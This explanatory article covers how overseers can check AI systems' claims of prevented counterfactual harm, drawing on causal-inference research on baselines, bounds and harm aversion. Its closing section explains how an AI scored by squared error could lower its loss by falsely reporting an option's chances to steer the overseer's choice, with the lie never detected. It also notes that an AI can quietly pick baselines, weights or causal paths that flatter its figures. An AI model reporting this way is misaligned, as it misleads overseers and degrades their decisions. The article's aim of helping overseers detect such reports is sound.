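# Verifying AI Systems' Estimates of Counterfactual Harm

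## What an AI claims when it says an action prevented harm

Counterfactual harm is the amount by which an action leaves someone worse off than they would have been under a baseline alternative, such as usual care or doing nothing. If they are no worse off, it is zero. AI systems that choose or recommend actions can offer estimates of this quantity to justify their actions, comparing what happened with the harm that would have followed had they acted otherwise. An overseer, the person or body that must decide whether to accept such a claim, sees only what happened. The counterfactual outcome, what would have happened under the other action, never occurs for the same case.

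The difficulty is older than AI. Doctors face it whenever a patient recovers after taking a drug, and much of the theory comes from medical statistics. More recently, researchers have tried to account for harm in the objectives they give machines, which has forced them to define harm precisely.

A hypothetical hospital ward has an AI system that can start treatments. For every patient admitted with a certain condition, the AI starts a treatment that the ward's clinicians give to only one such patient in ten. It defends this by saying that survival is 80% under its policy and 77% under usual care.

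When an AI says an action prevented harm, an overseer could take it to mean three different things. The first is that the AI's rule improves average survival. For example, 80 in 100 people with the condition would live if the rule were applied to everyone, compared with 77 if clinicians carried on as before. The second is a claim about how many people the rule saves and how many it kills who would otherwise have lived. The third is that a particular patient is alive because of what the AI did. The average does not show how many people did worse under the rule, and even that number would not show who they were.

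### Potential outcomes

Statisticians express all three claims in terms of potential outcomes. Each patient has one potential outcome for each action the ward could take. Here, those are what would happen with the treatment and what would happen without it. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) uses this pair of outcomes to sort patients into four types.

| With treatment | Without treatment | Type of patient |
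|---|---|---|
| dies | survives | harmed |
| survives | dies | saved |
| survives | survives | survives either way |
| dies | dies | dies either way |

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) stresses that nobody can observe more than one potential outcome for any individual, so once the ward acts, the other outcome can't be observed. A patient who dies after treatment either was harmed by it or would have died anyway, and the death certificate is the same in both cases.

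The average effect is the difference in average outcome between two actions or policies. Patients who would live either way or die either way do not affect this difference, so the gain in survival equals the share saved minus the share harmed. The ward AI's three-point gain in survival could come from saving 3 patients in every 100 and harming none, or from saving 13 and harming 10. The fraction harmed, meaning the share of people who do worse than they would have done under the baseline, is zero in the first case and 10% in the second.

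A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, and the policy value is the average outcome if that rule governed everyone. Usual care is a policy too, even if nobody has written it down. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives a small example in which the policy with the highest value is not the one that does the least harm. Four patients each receive surgery or medication at two successive points. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half the time it leaves the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the rate of harm to a quarter. An AI judged only on the total would choose surgery both times and could truthfully call it the better policy.

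The claim about the average is the easiest of the three to support, though still difficult. The 77% can come straight from the ward's records, but the AI has to estimate the 80% from the one patient in ten whom clinicians treated, because the ward has never treated everyone. This requires overlap, which means that the records include enough treated patients of every kind the AI would treat. If clinicians never gave the treatment to anyone over 80, the records can't show how people over 80 respond to it. The estimate must also be free of hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the decision to treat and the outcome. For example, clinicians may have picked patients who looked strong at the bedside and would have done well anyway. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning treatment by chance, but it never shows both potential outcomes for the same person, so the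 fraction harmed can stay uncertain however much data there is.

The strongest claim is one about a named patient. Suppose the AI treated a Mr Osei, and he lived. Anyone who says the AI saved him is placing him in one particular row of the table. They are also assuming something about what clinicians would have done with him, which "usual care" doesn't specify, because clinicians treat one patient in ten and he might have been the one.

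There may be no fact about whether Mr Osei would have recovered without treatment. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, consider a choice between two revolvers, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. The spin of the cylinder is part of the treatment, and nothing about the player predicts where it will stop. They suggest handling such potential outcomes as random. On that view, a player has a certain chance of surviving each gun, and no hidden fact determines whether the player would have survived the other gun. If recovery from an illness involves the same sort of chance, the AI can truthfully say at most that treatment improved Mr Osei's odds.

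### The formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparison into a formula. Suppose an AI takes action a in situation x, with outcome y. The harm, relative to a baseline action ā, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P( Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y ) · max{ 0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y) }

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ to which the baseline might have led.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person affected, judged by that person's preferences regardless of the AI's goals. The subtraction gives the shortfall, which is how much better the baseline's outcome would have been than the actual one. The "max" replaces any negative shortfall with zero, so that a case where the action helped does not cancel a case where it hurt. P is the probability that the baseline would have produced the outcome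 y′, given everything now known about the case, including how it turned out.

Records of outcomes are not enough to determine that probability. Calculating it requires a causal model, a set of equations for how outcomes come about, with terms for factors nobody recorded, such as a patient's natural resistance to the disease. When an AI calculates the probability itself, it uses its own causal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's expected counterfactual harm this way, with the AI's internal model in place of the true one. The same formula can therefore give a different result under the AI's model than under the true one.

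In the ward example, survival scores 1 and death scores 0. A patient who survives has therefore suffered no harm. For a patient who dies, the harm is the probability that they would have lived under the baseline. The average harm over all patients, taken before anyone knows their outcomes, is the fraction harmed.

Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction the other way round, and Richens and colleagues prove that the two are linked:

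E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

The difference in expected utility between the action and the baseline equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. This holds because, for any pair of outcomes, either the benefit or the harm is zero, so benefit minus harm is just the difference in utility. The average of that difference depends only on the average utility under each action, not on which outcomes would have occurred together in the same person. On the ward, the difference in expected utility is 0.80 − 0.77 = 0.03. That might be a benefit of 0.03 and no harm, or a benefit of 0.13 and a harm of 0.10, and an overseer cannot determine which from the difference alone.

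Richens and colleagues think the split matters, and they illustrate why with two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% on both. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, whereas Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. They say doctors systematically favour Treatment 1, but an AI that considers only survival would rate the two equally. They propose subtracting harm from utility, with an extra weight they call harm aversion. When they applied this method to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, it favoured lower doses. A dose somewhat below the one with the greatest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the effect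 by only 2%.

Others doubt that individual harm should enter the decision at all. Sarvet and Stensrud compare it with what they call an interventionist definition, under which a treatment harms a patient if patients with the same relevant features do worse on it on average. Experiments can measure this average difference. They also point out that medicine accepts either of two treatments with equal average results as proper care, although some patients may survive on one and die on the other. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, add that people using either definition will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

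The two approaches diverge when someone gives a harm more weight than an equal benefit. In the revolver example, this can lead to a strange choice. Suppose that what one gun would do to a player is independent of what the other would do. Switching from the one-in-six gun to the one-in-seven gun then saves 6 of every 42 players and kills 5 who would have lived, so anyone who weights a harm at more than 1.2 times a benefit has to stay with the deadlier gun. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) responds by applying the same figures to bail decisions, where 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest after simple release and 6/7 under cash bail. Preferring release does not look absurd there, because bail is itself a burden. Extra weight on harm seems defensible in some settings and absurd in others, so the overseer should set the weight, and an AI that has built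 one into its figures should disclose it.

### The choice of baseline

In the ward example, survival would be 74% if nobody had the treatment and 82% under the best available policy, which might give some patients a newer drug. On balance, the AI's policy saves six more lives per hundred patients than no treatment and three more than usual care, but two fewer than the best available policy. All three figures are correct, but the six lives attributed to the AI in the first comparison include three that clinicians were already saving by giving the treatment to the tenth of patients who gained most from it.

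Richens and colleagues call the baseline the default action and leave it to be specified before the calculation starts. They suggest a placebo when assessing a medicine's harms and standard clinical practice when assessing negligence.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead compare the outcome with a default utility, a level of well-being that isn't tied to any particular action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when some alternative would have brought about a better one. They object to default actions with the case of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a medicine that sets off a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the default-action formula returns zero harm, because the doctor took that action.

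A default utility covers that case, but someone has to choose its level. On Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's account, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States but not in much of Europe. Their paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives a medical example. A medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would restore full health, at a utility of 1, but has a small probability p of killing the patient. If the default is full health, the medicine does harm of 0.5 and surgery does expected harm of p, so surgery is the less harmful choice. If the patient has long been used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and surgery does expected harm of 0.5p, so the medicine is the less harmful choice.

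Beckers and colleagues also rework the two treatments from Richens and colleagues, and find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with the original 0% and 10%. The 16% are patients who die on Treatment 1 but would have lived on Treatment 2. They count as harmed because Beckers and colleagues compare each action with all the alternatives at once. The original figures take no treatment as the default, and Beckers and colleagues object that this makes a hospital that treats nobody less harmful than one that uses Treatment 2 and saves 80% of its patients. Richens and colleagues answer that the rival definition counts harmless actions as harmful, and that nobody can compute it except in simple causal models. Beckers and colleagues concede that their definition is too hard to compute in the worst case, but expect real cases to be small enough.

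For an overseer, a default action or policy is usually more practical than a default utility, because clinicians carry out usual care and records describe it. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) came to a similar view in *Do No Harm*, where they trained simulated vehicles to avoid harm. They already had a default policy, such as braking, but would have had to derive a default utility by analysing the vehicle's dynamics. However, as with the allergic patient, an AI that does whatever the baseline does will score zero harm however badly things go.

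People can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether someone was harmed, because they compare the outcome with different baselines. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do, but misses an operable tumour in one patient, who dies. The family compares the death with what a human reader would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy.

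A baseline that moves causes trouble of another kind. Sawant and Stensrud construct an example with three options for latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest keep the latent infection.
- Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, with side effects, and leave half with an extensively drug-resistant infection.
- Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with an infection that resists fewer drugs.

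In this example, outcomes are ranked from death up to a cure without side effects, with latent infection above either kind of resistant infection. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. If a ward compared each new version of its AI with the previous one, every version could pass and most patients could still end up worse off than at the start. This is possible because the count leaves out the size of each harm. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which cannot produce such a cycle.

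### "It would have happened anyway"

Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. The formula compares Bob's position with what it would have been if Alice had not robbed him. He is no worse off, so the formula gives zero harm, but few people would accept that as a defence of what Alice did.

The usual fix is to hold the other facts constant. Eve did not in fact rob Bob, so if we keep that fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob still has his clubs, and the harm is their full value. For such cases, Richens and colleagues provide a path-dependent version of their measure, which counts only the effects that travel along chosen causal routes. Here it would count the direct effect of Alice's action on Bob and exclude the effect through Eve. Beckers and colleagues reach the same result through their definition of causation, which allows some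 facts to stay as they were while the action changes. They use it to explain why a fatal heart attack harms a man whom a cannonball would have killed a millisecond later. They also worry that free choice of the causal routes lets whoever builds the model tailor the answer. This is a greater concern when the AI under review builds the model.

The same defence explains part of the disagreement over Treatment 2. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100, ten of whom would have died of the disease anyway. Richens and colleagues' basic formula leaves those ten out, while Beckers and colleagues count all twenty as deaths that the treatment caused. An AI that reports a 10% harm rate is telling the truth, but it is applying Alice's defence to the treatment. An overseer can ask for both the number of deaths the treatment caused and the share of those patients who would have died without it.

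In other cases the defence is a good one. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that detects a stationary vehicle it will hit in eight seconds. The autonomous car's driver, also called Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Unlike the theft, this left the victim better off, since he would have suffered much worse injuries had the car done nothing. The manufacturer can fairly say that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved round the obstacle in time. If he is right about his driving, the manufacturer's comparison was accurate but misleading, because it left out the option that would have spared him. When an AI says that the alternative was worse, the overseer needs the full list of alternatives it considered.

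### What to settle before checking any figure

An overseer can save work by not examining an estimate of prevented harm until the AI, or whoever runs it, has said which baseline the estimate uses. A baseline of "usual care" needs a place and a date, since practice differs between hospitals and changes from year to year. It is best to choose the baseline before the results come in, when nobody knows which choice will make the AI look better.

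The size of the claimed benefit depends on which people the claim covers. The ward AI's three points are an average over everyone with the condition. One patient in ten would get the treatment under either policy, so the whole gain goes to the other nine, who gain about 3.3 points on average. Totals can also hide who bears the harm. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, and observe that people would feel quite differently about them if one policy's victims all came from a single identifiable group.

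An AI's claim that an action prevented harm depends on which outcome it considers and how it scores that outcome. Considering only survival leaves out side effects, disability and cost. When the scale has more than two levels, the choice of scores can determine the result. Sawant and Stensrud show this with their tuberculosis options. One set of scores puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses the whole order, even though both sets rank the six possible outcomes identically.

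A claim that an action prevented harm also needs to specify a period. Vaskov and colleagues compare their vehicles with the default policy over an open-ended future, because a vehicle can take several steps to reach a position where it can no longer avoid a crash, and comparing one step at a time would miss that harm. On a hospital ward, the risk is that the period ends too soon. If the AI measures survival to discharge, it will count patients as saved even when the treatment only delays their deaths until the week after they leave.

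## What data can never show about individual harm

A large enough randomised trial can measure the average effect to any desired precision, because random assignment makes the patients in its two arms alike on average. But it does not determine the fraction of patients harmed, because each patient is in only one arm.

The two treatments from Richens and colleagues show how much a trial can miss. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of every 100 patients, the numbers of each type are:

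| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed (survive only without treatment) | 0 | 10 |
| Saved (survive only with treatment) | 30 | 40 |
| Survive either way | 50 | 40 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |
| **Total who survive with treatment** | 80 | 80 |
| **Total who survive without treatment** | 50 | 50 |

A trial comparing either treatment with no treatment gives only the two totals at the bottom, which are the same for both treatments. Enrolling a million patients would make the totals more precise but would reveal nothing about the four rows above them.

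### The range a trial allows

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would determine its value. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proves exactly when the fraction of patients harmed by switching from one policy to another is identified. For almost every kind of patient distinguishable in the records, either the two policies must take the same action, or at least one of the two actions must have a guaranteed outcome, which is rare in medicine. For example, if patients with a particular gene always survived untreated, every death among treated patients with that gene would be a harm, so counting those deaths would be enough.

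Without it, the data give only a range. Write S₀(x) for the survival rate without treatment among patients of recorded type x, and S₁(x) for their survival rate with treatment. If everyone switches from no treatment to treatment, Kallus's bounds on the fraction harmed are

least = average over x of max{ 0, S₀(x) − S₁(x) }

most = average over x of min{ S₀(x), 1 − S₁(x) }

The upper bound holds because every harmed patient belongs to two groups, those who would survive if untreated and those who would die if treated, so the harmed can't outnumber the smaller group. The lower bound applies when treatment lowers survival. If survival among some type of patient falls by ten percentage points, treatment must have harmed at least ten in every hundred of them.

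If no patient characteristics are recorded, the share of patients harmed by either treatment above is at least max{0, 0.5 − 0.8} = 0 and at most min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.20. The true shares, 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.10 for Treatment 2, both lie in that range. Kallus also proves that the bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data, so no analysis of the same data can narrow the range without adding an assumption.

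### What a marker adds

Suppose a blood test done before treatment splits patients into two equal halves. Without treatment, 90% of patients survive in the half with a good outlook and 10% in the half with a poor outlook. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients in each half and kills the rest. Treatment 1 cures 60% in each half and has no effect on the rest, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% survive in the good half and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% in the poor half. We can now work out the bounds in each half and average them.

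| | Survive untreated | Survive treated | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1, good outlook | 90% | 96% | 0 | min{90, 4} = 4% |
| Treatment 1, poor outlook | 10% | 64% | 0 | min{10, 36} = 10% |
| **Treatment 1, everyone** | 50% | 80% | **0** | **7%** |
| Treatment 2, good outlook | 90% | 80% | 90 − 80 = 10% | min{90, 20} = 20% |
| Treatment 2, poor outlook | 10% | 80% | 0 | min{10, 20} = 10% |
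| **Treatment 2, everyone** | 50% | 80% | **5%** | **15%** |

The marker proves, without a causal model, that Treatment 2 harms at least 5% of people. It does not prove that Treatment 1 is harmless, which could still harm up to 7%. It doesn't even prove that Treatment 2 harms more people than Treatment 1, because the two ranges overlap between 5% and 7%. No one can identify the harmed patients within the good half.

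The same test also shows how to reduce the harm. If doctors gave Treatment 2 only to patients with a poor outlook, overall survival would rise from 80% to 85%, and the most harm it could do would fall to 5%. Doctors would make the same change without considering counterfactuals, because Treatment 2 lowers survival from 90% to 80% among patients with a good outlook. In general, the lower bound in Kallus's formula rises above zero only when some recorded type of patient does worse on average with the treatment, so any harm the data can prove also appears in a comparison of averages.

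These bounds apply to trials and to ordinary records that are free of hidden confounding. With a limited number of patients, researchers have to estimate the survival rates using statistical models. Kallus's method still gives valid bounds when most of those models are wrong, though the bounds are wider than necessary.

### Learning from what patients choose

A patient's own choice of treatment can also serve as a marker. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a drug for a deadly disease, with the same trial results for men and women. A survey then records what happened to people who were free to take or refuse the drug. Seventy per cent of each sex took it.

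| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survive with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Trial: survive without it | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: survive, among those who took it | 27% | 70% |
| Survey: survive, among those who refused it | 70% | 70% |
| **Saved by the drug** | 28% | 49% |
| **Harmed by the drug** | 0 | 21% |

The last two rows follow from the first four. Men who took the drug and lived make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. That equals the survival rate among treated men in the trial, so all the men who refused the drug would have died if treated. Yet 70% of them lived without it, so the drug would kill 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. The same reasoning shows that every woman who refused the drug would have survived on it and every woman who took it would have died without it, so the drug harms no women.

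*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) gives the general formula. Under one part of it, the fraction harmed is at least the survival rate under free choice minus the survival rate when everyone gets the drug. For men, that is 70% − 49% = 21%. The fraction also can't be more than 21%, because only 21% of men survive untreated, so the lower and upper bounds are equal here, though they usually differ.

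Tian and Pearl also apply their bounds to one person, Mr B, who survived without a drug and is now considering taking it as a painkiller. Only 0.2% of the people who chose the drug died, compared with 1.6% of those assigned it in a trial. For people who, like Mr B, avoided the drug and lived, the risk of dying had they taken it could be as high as 3.1%, almost twice the trial's figure.

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman can take their drug without hesitation, while a man has a serious decision to make. They also suggest looking for a marker that identifies the 21% of men whom the drug would kill. If doctors withheld it from those men, male survival would rise from 49% to 70%, the rate men in the survey had already reached by choosing for themselves whether to take it.

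All of this assumes that the survey and the trial drew on the same population, and that a person responds to a drug the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on the second assumption, because taking part in a study creates its own fears and expectations. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, describe a case in which even two trials did not match. The TARGET study of osteoarthritis compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others, under nearly identical protocols. Patients at the two sets of centres differed from the start, and so did the results for lumiracoxib. A trial and a survey are likely to differ more than these two sets of centres did.

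### Whether individual harm should guide decisions

Dawid and Senn call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided", mainly because they argue it leads to more deaths. Suppose a doctor will treat only if the chance of saving a patient is more than three times the chance of harming him. For men, the drug has a 49% chance of saving and a 21% chance of harming, so the doctor withholds it and 21% of men survive. A doctor who looks only at average survival gives every man the drug, and 49% survive.

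Sarvet and Stensrud also point out that giving harms extra weight can lead to more deaths, as it did with the two revolvers. They question why a death caused by treating should count for more than a death caused by not treating, when avoiding either one saves a life. Since no patient ever learns which type they were, nobody can later check whether a policy based on those types worked as intended.

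The usual answer is that some people do think killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, and accept that more patients will die as a result. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* argues that such preferences are coherent, and that statisticians should not tell decision-makers what to value. That seems right, but decision-makers can't weigh the additional deaths without knowing how many there would be. Anyone who proposes giving extra weight to harm should report that number, which in the example is 28 in every 100 men.

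Supporters also point out that courts ask whether a patient's injury would have happened "but for" the doctor's action. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that if the law demands certainty, this adds nothing. A court could be certain only if the patient was sure to die with treatment and sure to live without it, and experiments can establish each of these separately.

Mueller and Pearl replied to Sarvet and Stensrud that no rational decision-maker could do without counterfactuals. They compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which engineers need to calculate real quantities. As evidence, they cited the men in the example, for whom the drug's average effect is good and only the counterfactual analysis seems to reveal the danger.

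In their rejoinder, Sarvet and Stensrud rework the same data without counterfactual types. They split the men by whether they would choose to take the drug. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would take it and raises the rate by 70 points among men who would refuse it. These ordinary average effects show that the drug harms some men and which group it harms. Mueller and Pearl had used the information about choice in only one of their two analyses. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that the two approaches detect harm in exactly the same cases whenever the two kinds of data can be properly combined.

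Dawid and Senn also note that the example is strange. The bounds on the fraction harmed meet only because every man who refuses the drug would die on it and every man who takes it would die without it. When they vary the survey but keep the same trial results, these certainties disappear and the fraction harmed could be anything from 0 to 12%.

The rejoinder settles the question of detecting harm, but a decision-maker may also care about harm that the data neither prove nor rule out. Treatment 1 and Treatment 2 looked identical before the blood test, and someone who feared harm had reason to hesitate over both. Sarvet and Stensrud object that a range doesn't clearly determine what to do. One analyst might minimise the worst possible regret, another might plan for the worst possible outcome, and a third might guess how likely each value in the range is. They could choose different treatments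 no matter how much data they had.

A newer paper shows that the range is sometimes enough. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, point out that a decision-maker who counts each harm three times needs only to know which side of a limit the harm falls on. In the trial with 49% and 21% survival, those saved outnumber those harmed by 28 points. The drug therefore passes if it harms fewer than 14%, since 14% harmed would mean 42% saved. Dawid and Senn's variation, with its maximum of 12%, was meant to show that harm stays unknown, but it is enough to justify treatment by this rule. Watson and Beckers then construct a harder case from the same trial and different survey data:

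| What the decision-maker has | Possible harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The trial alone | 0 to 21% | undecided |
| The trial and the survey | 0 to 16% | undecided |
| Both, assuming the drug lowers nobody's chance of recovery | 0 to 11.5% | treat |
| Both, assuming the drug harms nobody | 0 | treat |

The last assumption can't help anyone find out whether the drug does harm. The one before it is weaker, because it allows that a patient whose chances improve may still, by bad luck, die when they would otherwise have lived. Data can sometimes contradict this weaker assumption but can't confirm it. Treatment 2 violates it by lowering survival in the half of patients with a good outlook, but a trial without the blood test would not reveal this.

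A harm rate is hard to interpret when recovery is partly a matter of chance, as in the example of the two revolvers, because even a useless drug then "harms" people. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without the drug, and the two outcomes are independent. A quarter of patients will die on the drug when they would have lived without it, and another quarter will live when they would have died without it. Watson and Beckers suggest using this background level as a guide when deciding how heavily to weigh harm. An overseer who hears that a policy harms 10% of patients should likewise ask how many a useless policy would have harmed.

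### Splitting harm by cause

A treatment can help in one way and hurt in another. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) separate indirect harm, which a treatment does through some intermediate factor such as a drug's toxicity, from direct harm, which it does in all other ways.

Direct and indirect harm don't add up to total harm. In one of their examples, a treatment's direct effect would turn a good outcome bad for half the population, but its indirect effect reverses this. For the other half, the direct effect helps and the indirect effect undoes the benefit. Everyone ends up where they would have been without treatment, so total harm is zero, even though each effect taken separately harms half the population.

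To study the paths, Yan and colleagues must assume sequential ignorability. This means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, no hidden factor links the treatment to the intermediate factor or the outcome, and none links the intermediate factor to the outcome. Randomising the treatment guarantees only the part about treatment. The assumption lets them work out how outcomes would be distributed if, say, patients took the drug but had the toxicity level they would have had without it. It doesn't show which outcomes the same person would have under different conditions, so they can still give only a range for the harm on each path.

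Yan and colleagues applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to better-off neighbourhoods. On average, moving improved adults' mental health. They estimate that the offer still left between 34% and 48% of adults with worse mental health than they would otherwise have had. Harm unrelated to neighbourhood poverty affected between 32% and 46%. For harm caused by the change in neighbourhood poverty, the range was 4% to 94%, which is too wide to be of much use to a policymaker. Any worsening on the scale of psychological distress counts as harm here, however small, so even the narrower ranges give little indication of how badly anyone suffered.

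### Training an AI to avoid individual harm

An AI that learns by trial and error needs a single number to learn from rather than a range. Li and colleagues train a policy on recorded outcomes after subtracting a penalty proportional to the estimated rate of harm. To estimate that rate, they assume that the records have no hidden confounding and use a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. The copula requires a value for ρ, the correlation between how well a patient would do under one action and how well the same patient would do under the other. Li and colleagues set ρ in advance because nobody can measure it.

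In the version based on the normal distribution, the rate of harm is

Φ( (r₀ − r₁) / √(σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁) )

where r₁ and r₀ are the average outcomes under the chosen action and the baseline, σ₁ and σ₀ are their standard deviations, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Suppose the chosen action is better by one point on average, and both standard deviations are one point. With ρ = 0, the formula gives a harm rate of 24%. With ρ = 0.5 it gives 16%, and with ρ = 1 it gives zero. The data are the same in all three cases.

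Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ, and they tried 0, 0.5 and 1 with 8,916 synthetic HIV patients followed for 60 months. They report a harm rate of 27% at all three values for a policy trained without regard to harm. With a medium penalty, the harm-averse policy had a rate of 8% when ρ was 0 and 11% when it was 0.5 or 1, and its average outcome was about 15% worse. These rates appear stable, but the comparison may understate how much the results depend on ρ, because the paper's formula would normally give the first policy a different harm rate at each value.

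### When a claim is more exact than the data allow

In the hospital ward example, suppose a trial has confirmed the AI's two figures: 80% of patients survive under its policy and 77% under usual care. The AI then adds that its policy harms only 1 patient in 100. An overseer can work out the range of harm that the trial allows. Survival didn't fall, so the policy may have harmed no one. Twenty patients in 100 die under the AI's policy, and all of them might have lived under usual care, so it could have harmed as many as 20. The AI's figure could be right, but 15 in 100 would fit the trial equally well.

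The overseer should then ask what narrowed the range from 0–20 to 1:

- If it was a marker, the AI should give survival rates for each group, so that someone else can recalculate the bounds.
- If it was data on what patients or clinicians chose, the overseer needs to know whether those patients resembled the ones in the trial.
- If it was a correlation or a causal model, the AI should repeat the calculation with other values that fit the data equally well, and report the whole spread.

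If the AI can't say what narrowed the range, the overseer should strike out the 1 and write "between 0 and 20".

Claims about individuals should be handled the same way, including the AI's claim that it saved Mr Osei, who was treated under its policy and lived. The policy saves at least 3 patients in 100, because survival is that much higher than under usual care, and at most 23, because only 23 in 100 die under usual care. Since 80 in 100 survive under the policy, the chance that a given survivor owes their life to it is between 3/80 and 23/80, or roughly 4% to 29%. If nothing else is known about Mr Osei, he would probably have lived under usual care too.

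An exact figure for harm matters most when the decision depends on it. Suppose an overseer counts each harm three times. If the AI's policy harms 1 patient in 100, it must save 4 to produce the three-point gain, and the overseer would approve it because 4 exceeds the weighted harm of 3. If it harms 2, it must save 5, and the overseer would reject it because the weighted harm is 6. The trial can't distinguish 1 from 2, so approval would rest on the AI's assumption. The overseer can wait until someone finds a marker that narrows the range, or can decide on average survival alone and record that the number harmed is unknown.

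## How far the AI's own estimate can be trusted

An AI may know more about a case than its overseer does. On the hospital ward, it could have read every note in a patient's file and compared the file with thousands of others, so its estimate of what would have happened under usual care might be the best one available. The overseer still has to decide whether the AI is reporting the estimate it actually reached. Whether it does so depends partly on what its developers rewarded during training, and even a reward for accuracy can encourage false reports if the overseer uses the AI's forecasts to choose what to do.

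### The forecast nobody can check

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. One of the most common is the squared error, also called the Brier score. If an AI forecasts success with probability r, its loss is (1 − r)² when the action succeeds and r² when it fails. If the true probability of success is p, the expected loss is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. An honest forecast therefore minimises the loss, as long as the forecast does not influence events. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The second term is the loss that remains after an honest forecast, because the outcome is still uncertain. It is largest when success and failure are equally likely and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain.

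Suppose an overseer asks an AI to forecast the chance of success for two options and takes the one with the higher forecast. Option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B succeeds 5% of the time. If the AI reports both figures honestly, the overseer takes A, and the AI's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead reports A as 4%, the overseer takes B, and the AI's expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The false report cuts the AI's expected loss by about four fifths and lowers the overseer's success rate from 60% to 5%.

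Nobody tries option A, so nobody discovers that the AI's forecast for it was false. An overseer who checks the AI's record will find that the options it gave a 5% chance of success succeeded 5% of the time, which looks like excellent forecasting.

An AI can behave this way without anyone intending it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this can happen. For example, developers who keep the most accurate of many models may end up with one that steers people towards predictable choices. A model trained only on historical data might also start steering people once its forecasts can influence events.

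Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that no scoring rule is strictly proper if the forecasts fully determine the overseer's choice, as Chen and Kash explain in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011). The score can depend only on the option taken, so an AI can change its forecasts for the other options without penalty, as long as the choice stays the same.

Othman and Sandholm found a partial remedy, which amounts to adding one point to the squared-error score for each success. An AI that forecasts r for the option taken then has an expected score of p² − (r − p)². In the example, the expected score is 0.36 if the AI is honest and 0.0025 if it lies about A, so it no longer gains by steering the overseer towards B.

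This remedy requires the overseer to say which outcomes count as successes. With more than two outcomes, the overseer also has to put a value on each, which Hudson notes is a famously difficult part of making AI do what people want. Othman and Sandholm proved that the overseer can't avoid this step, because with a single forecaster, no rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both that the overseer takes the best option and that the forecaster predicts its outcome honestly.

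The remedy also lets the AI report any forecast for B below 60% without changing its score, because the overseer still takes A. This is a serious problem for anyone checking a claim of prevented harm, because the claim depends on the forecast for the option not taken. Choosing A appears to have prevented 55 failures in every 100 cases if the AI puts B at 5%, but only one if it puts B at 59%.

### Giving every option a chance

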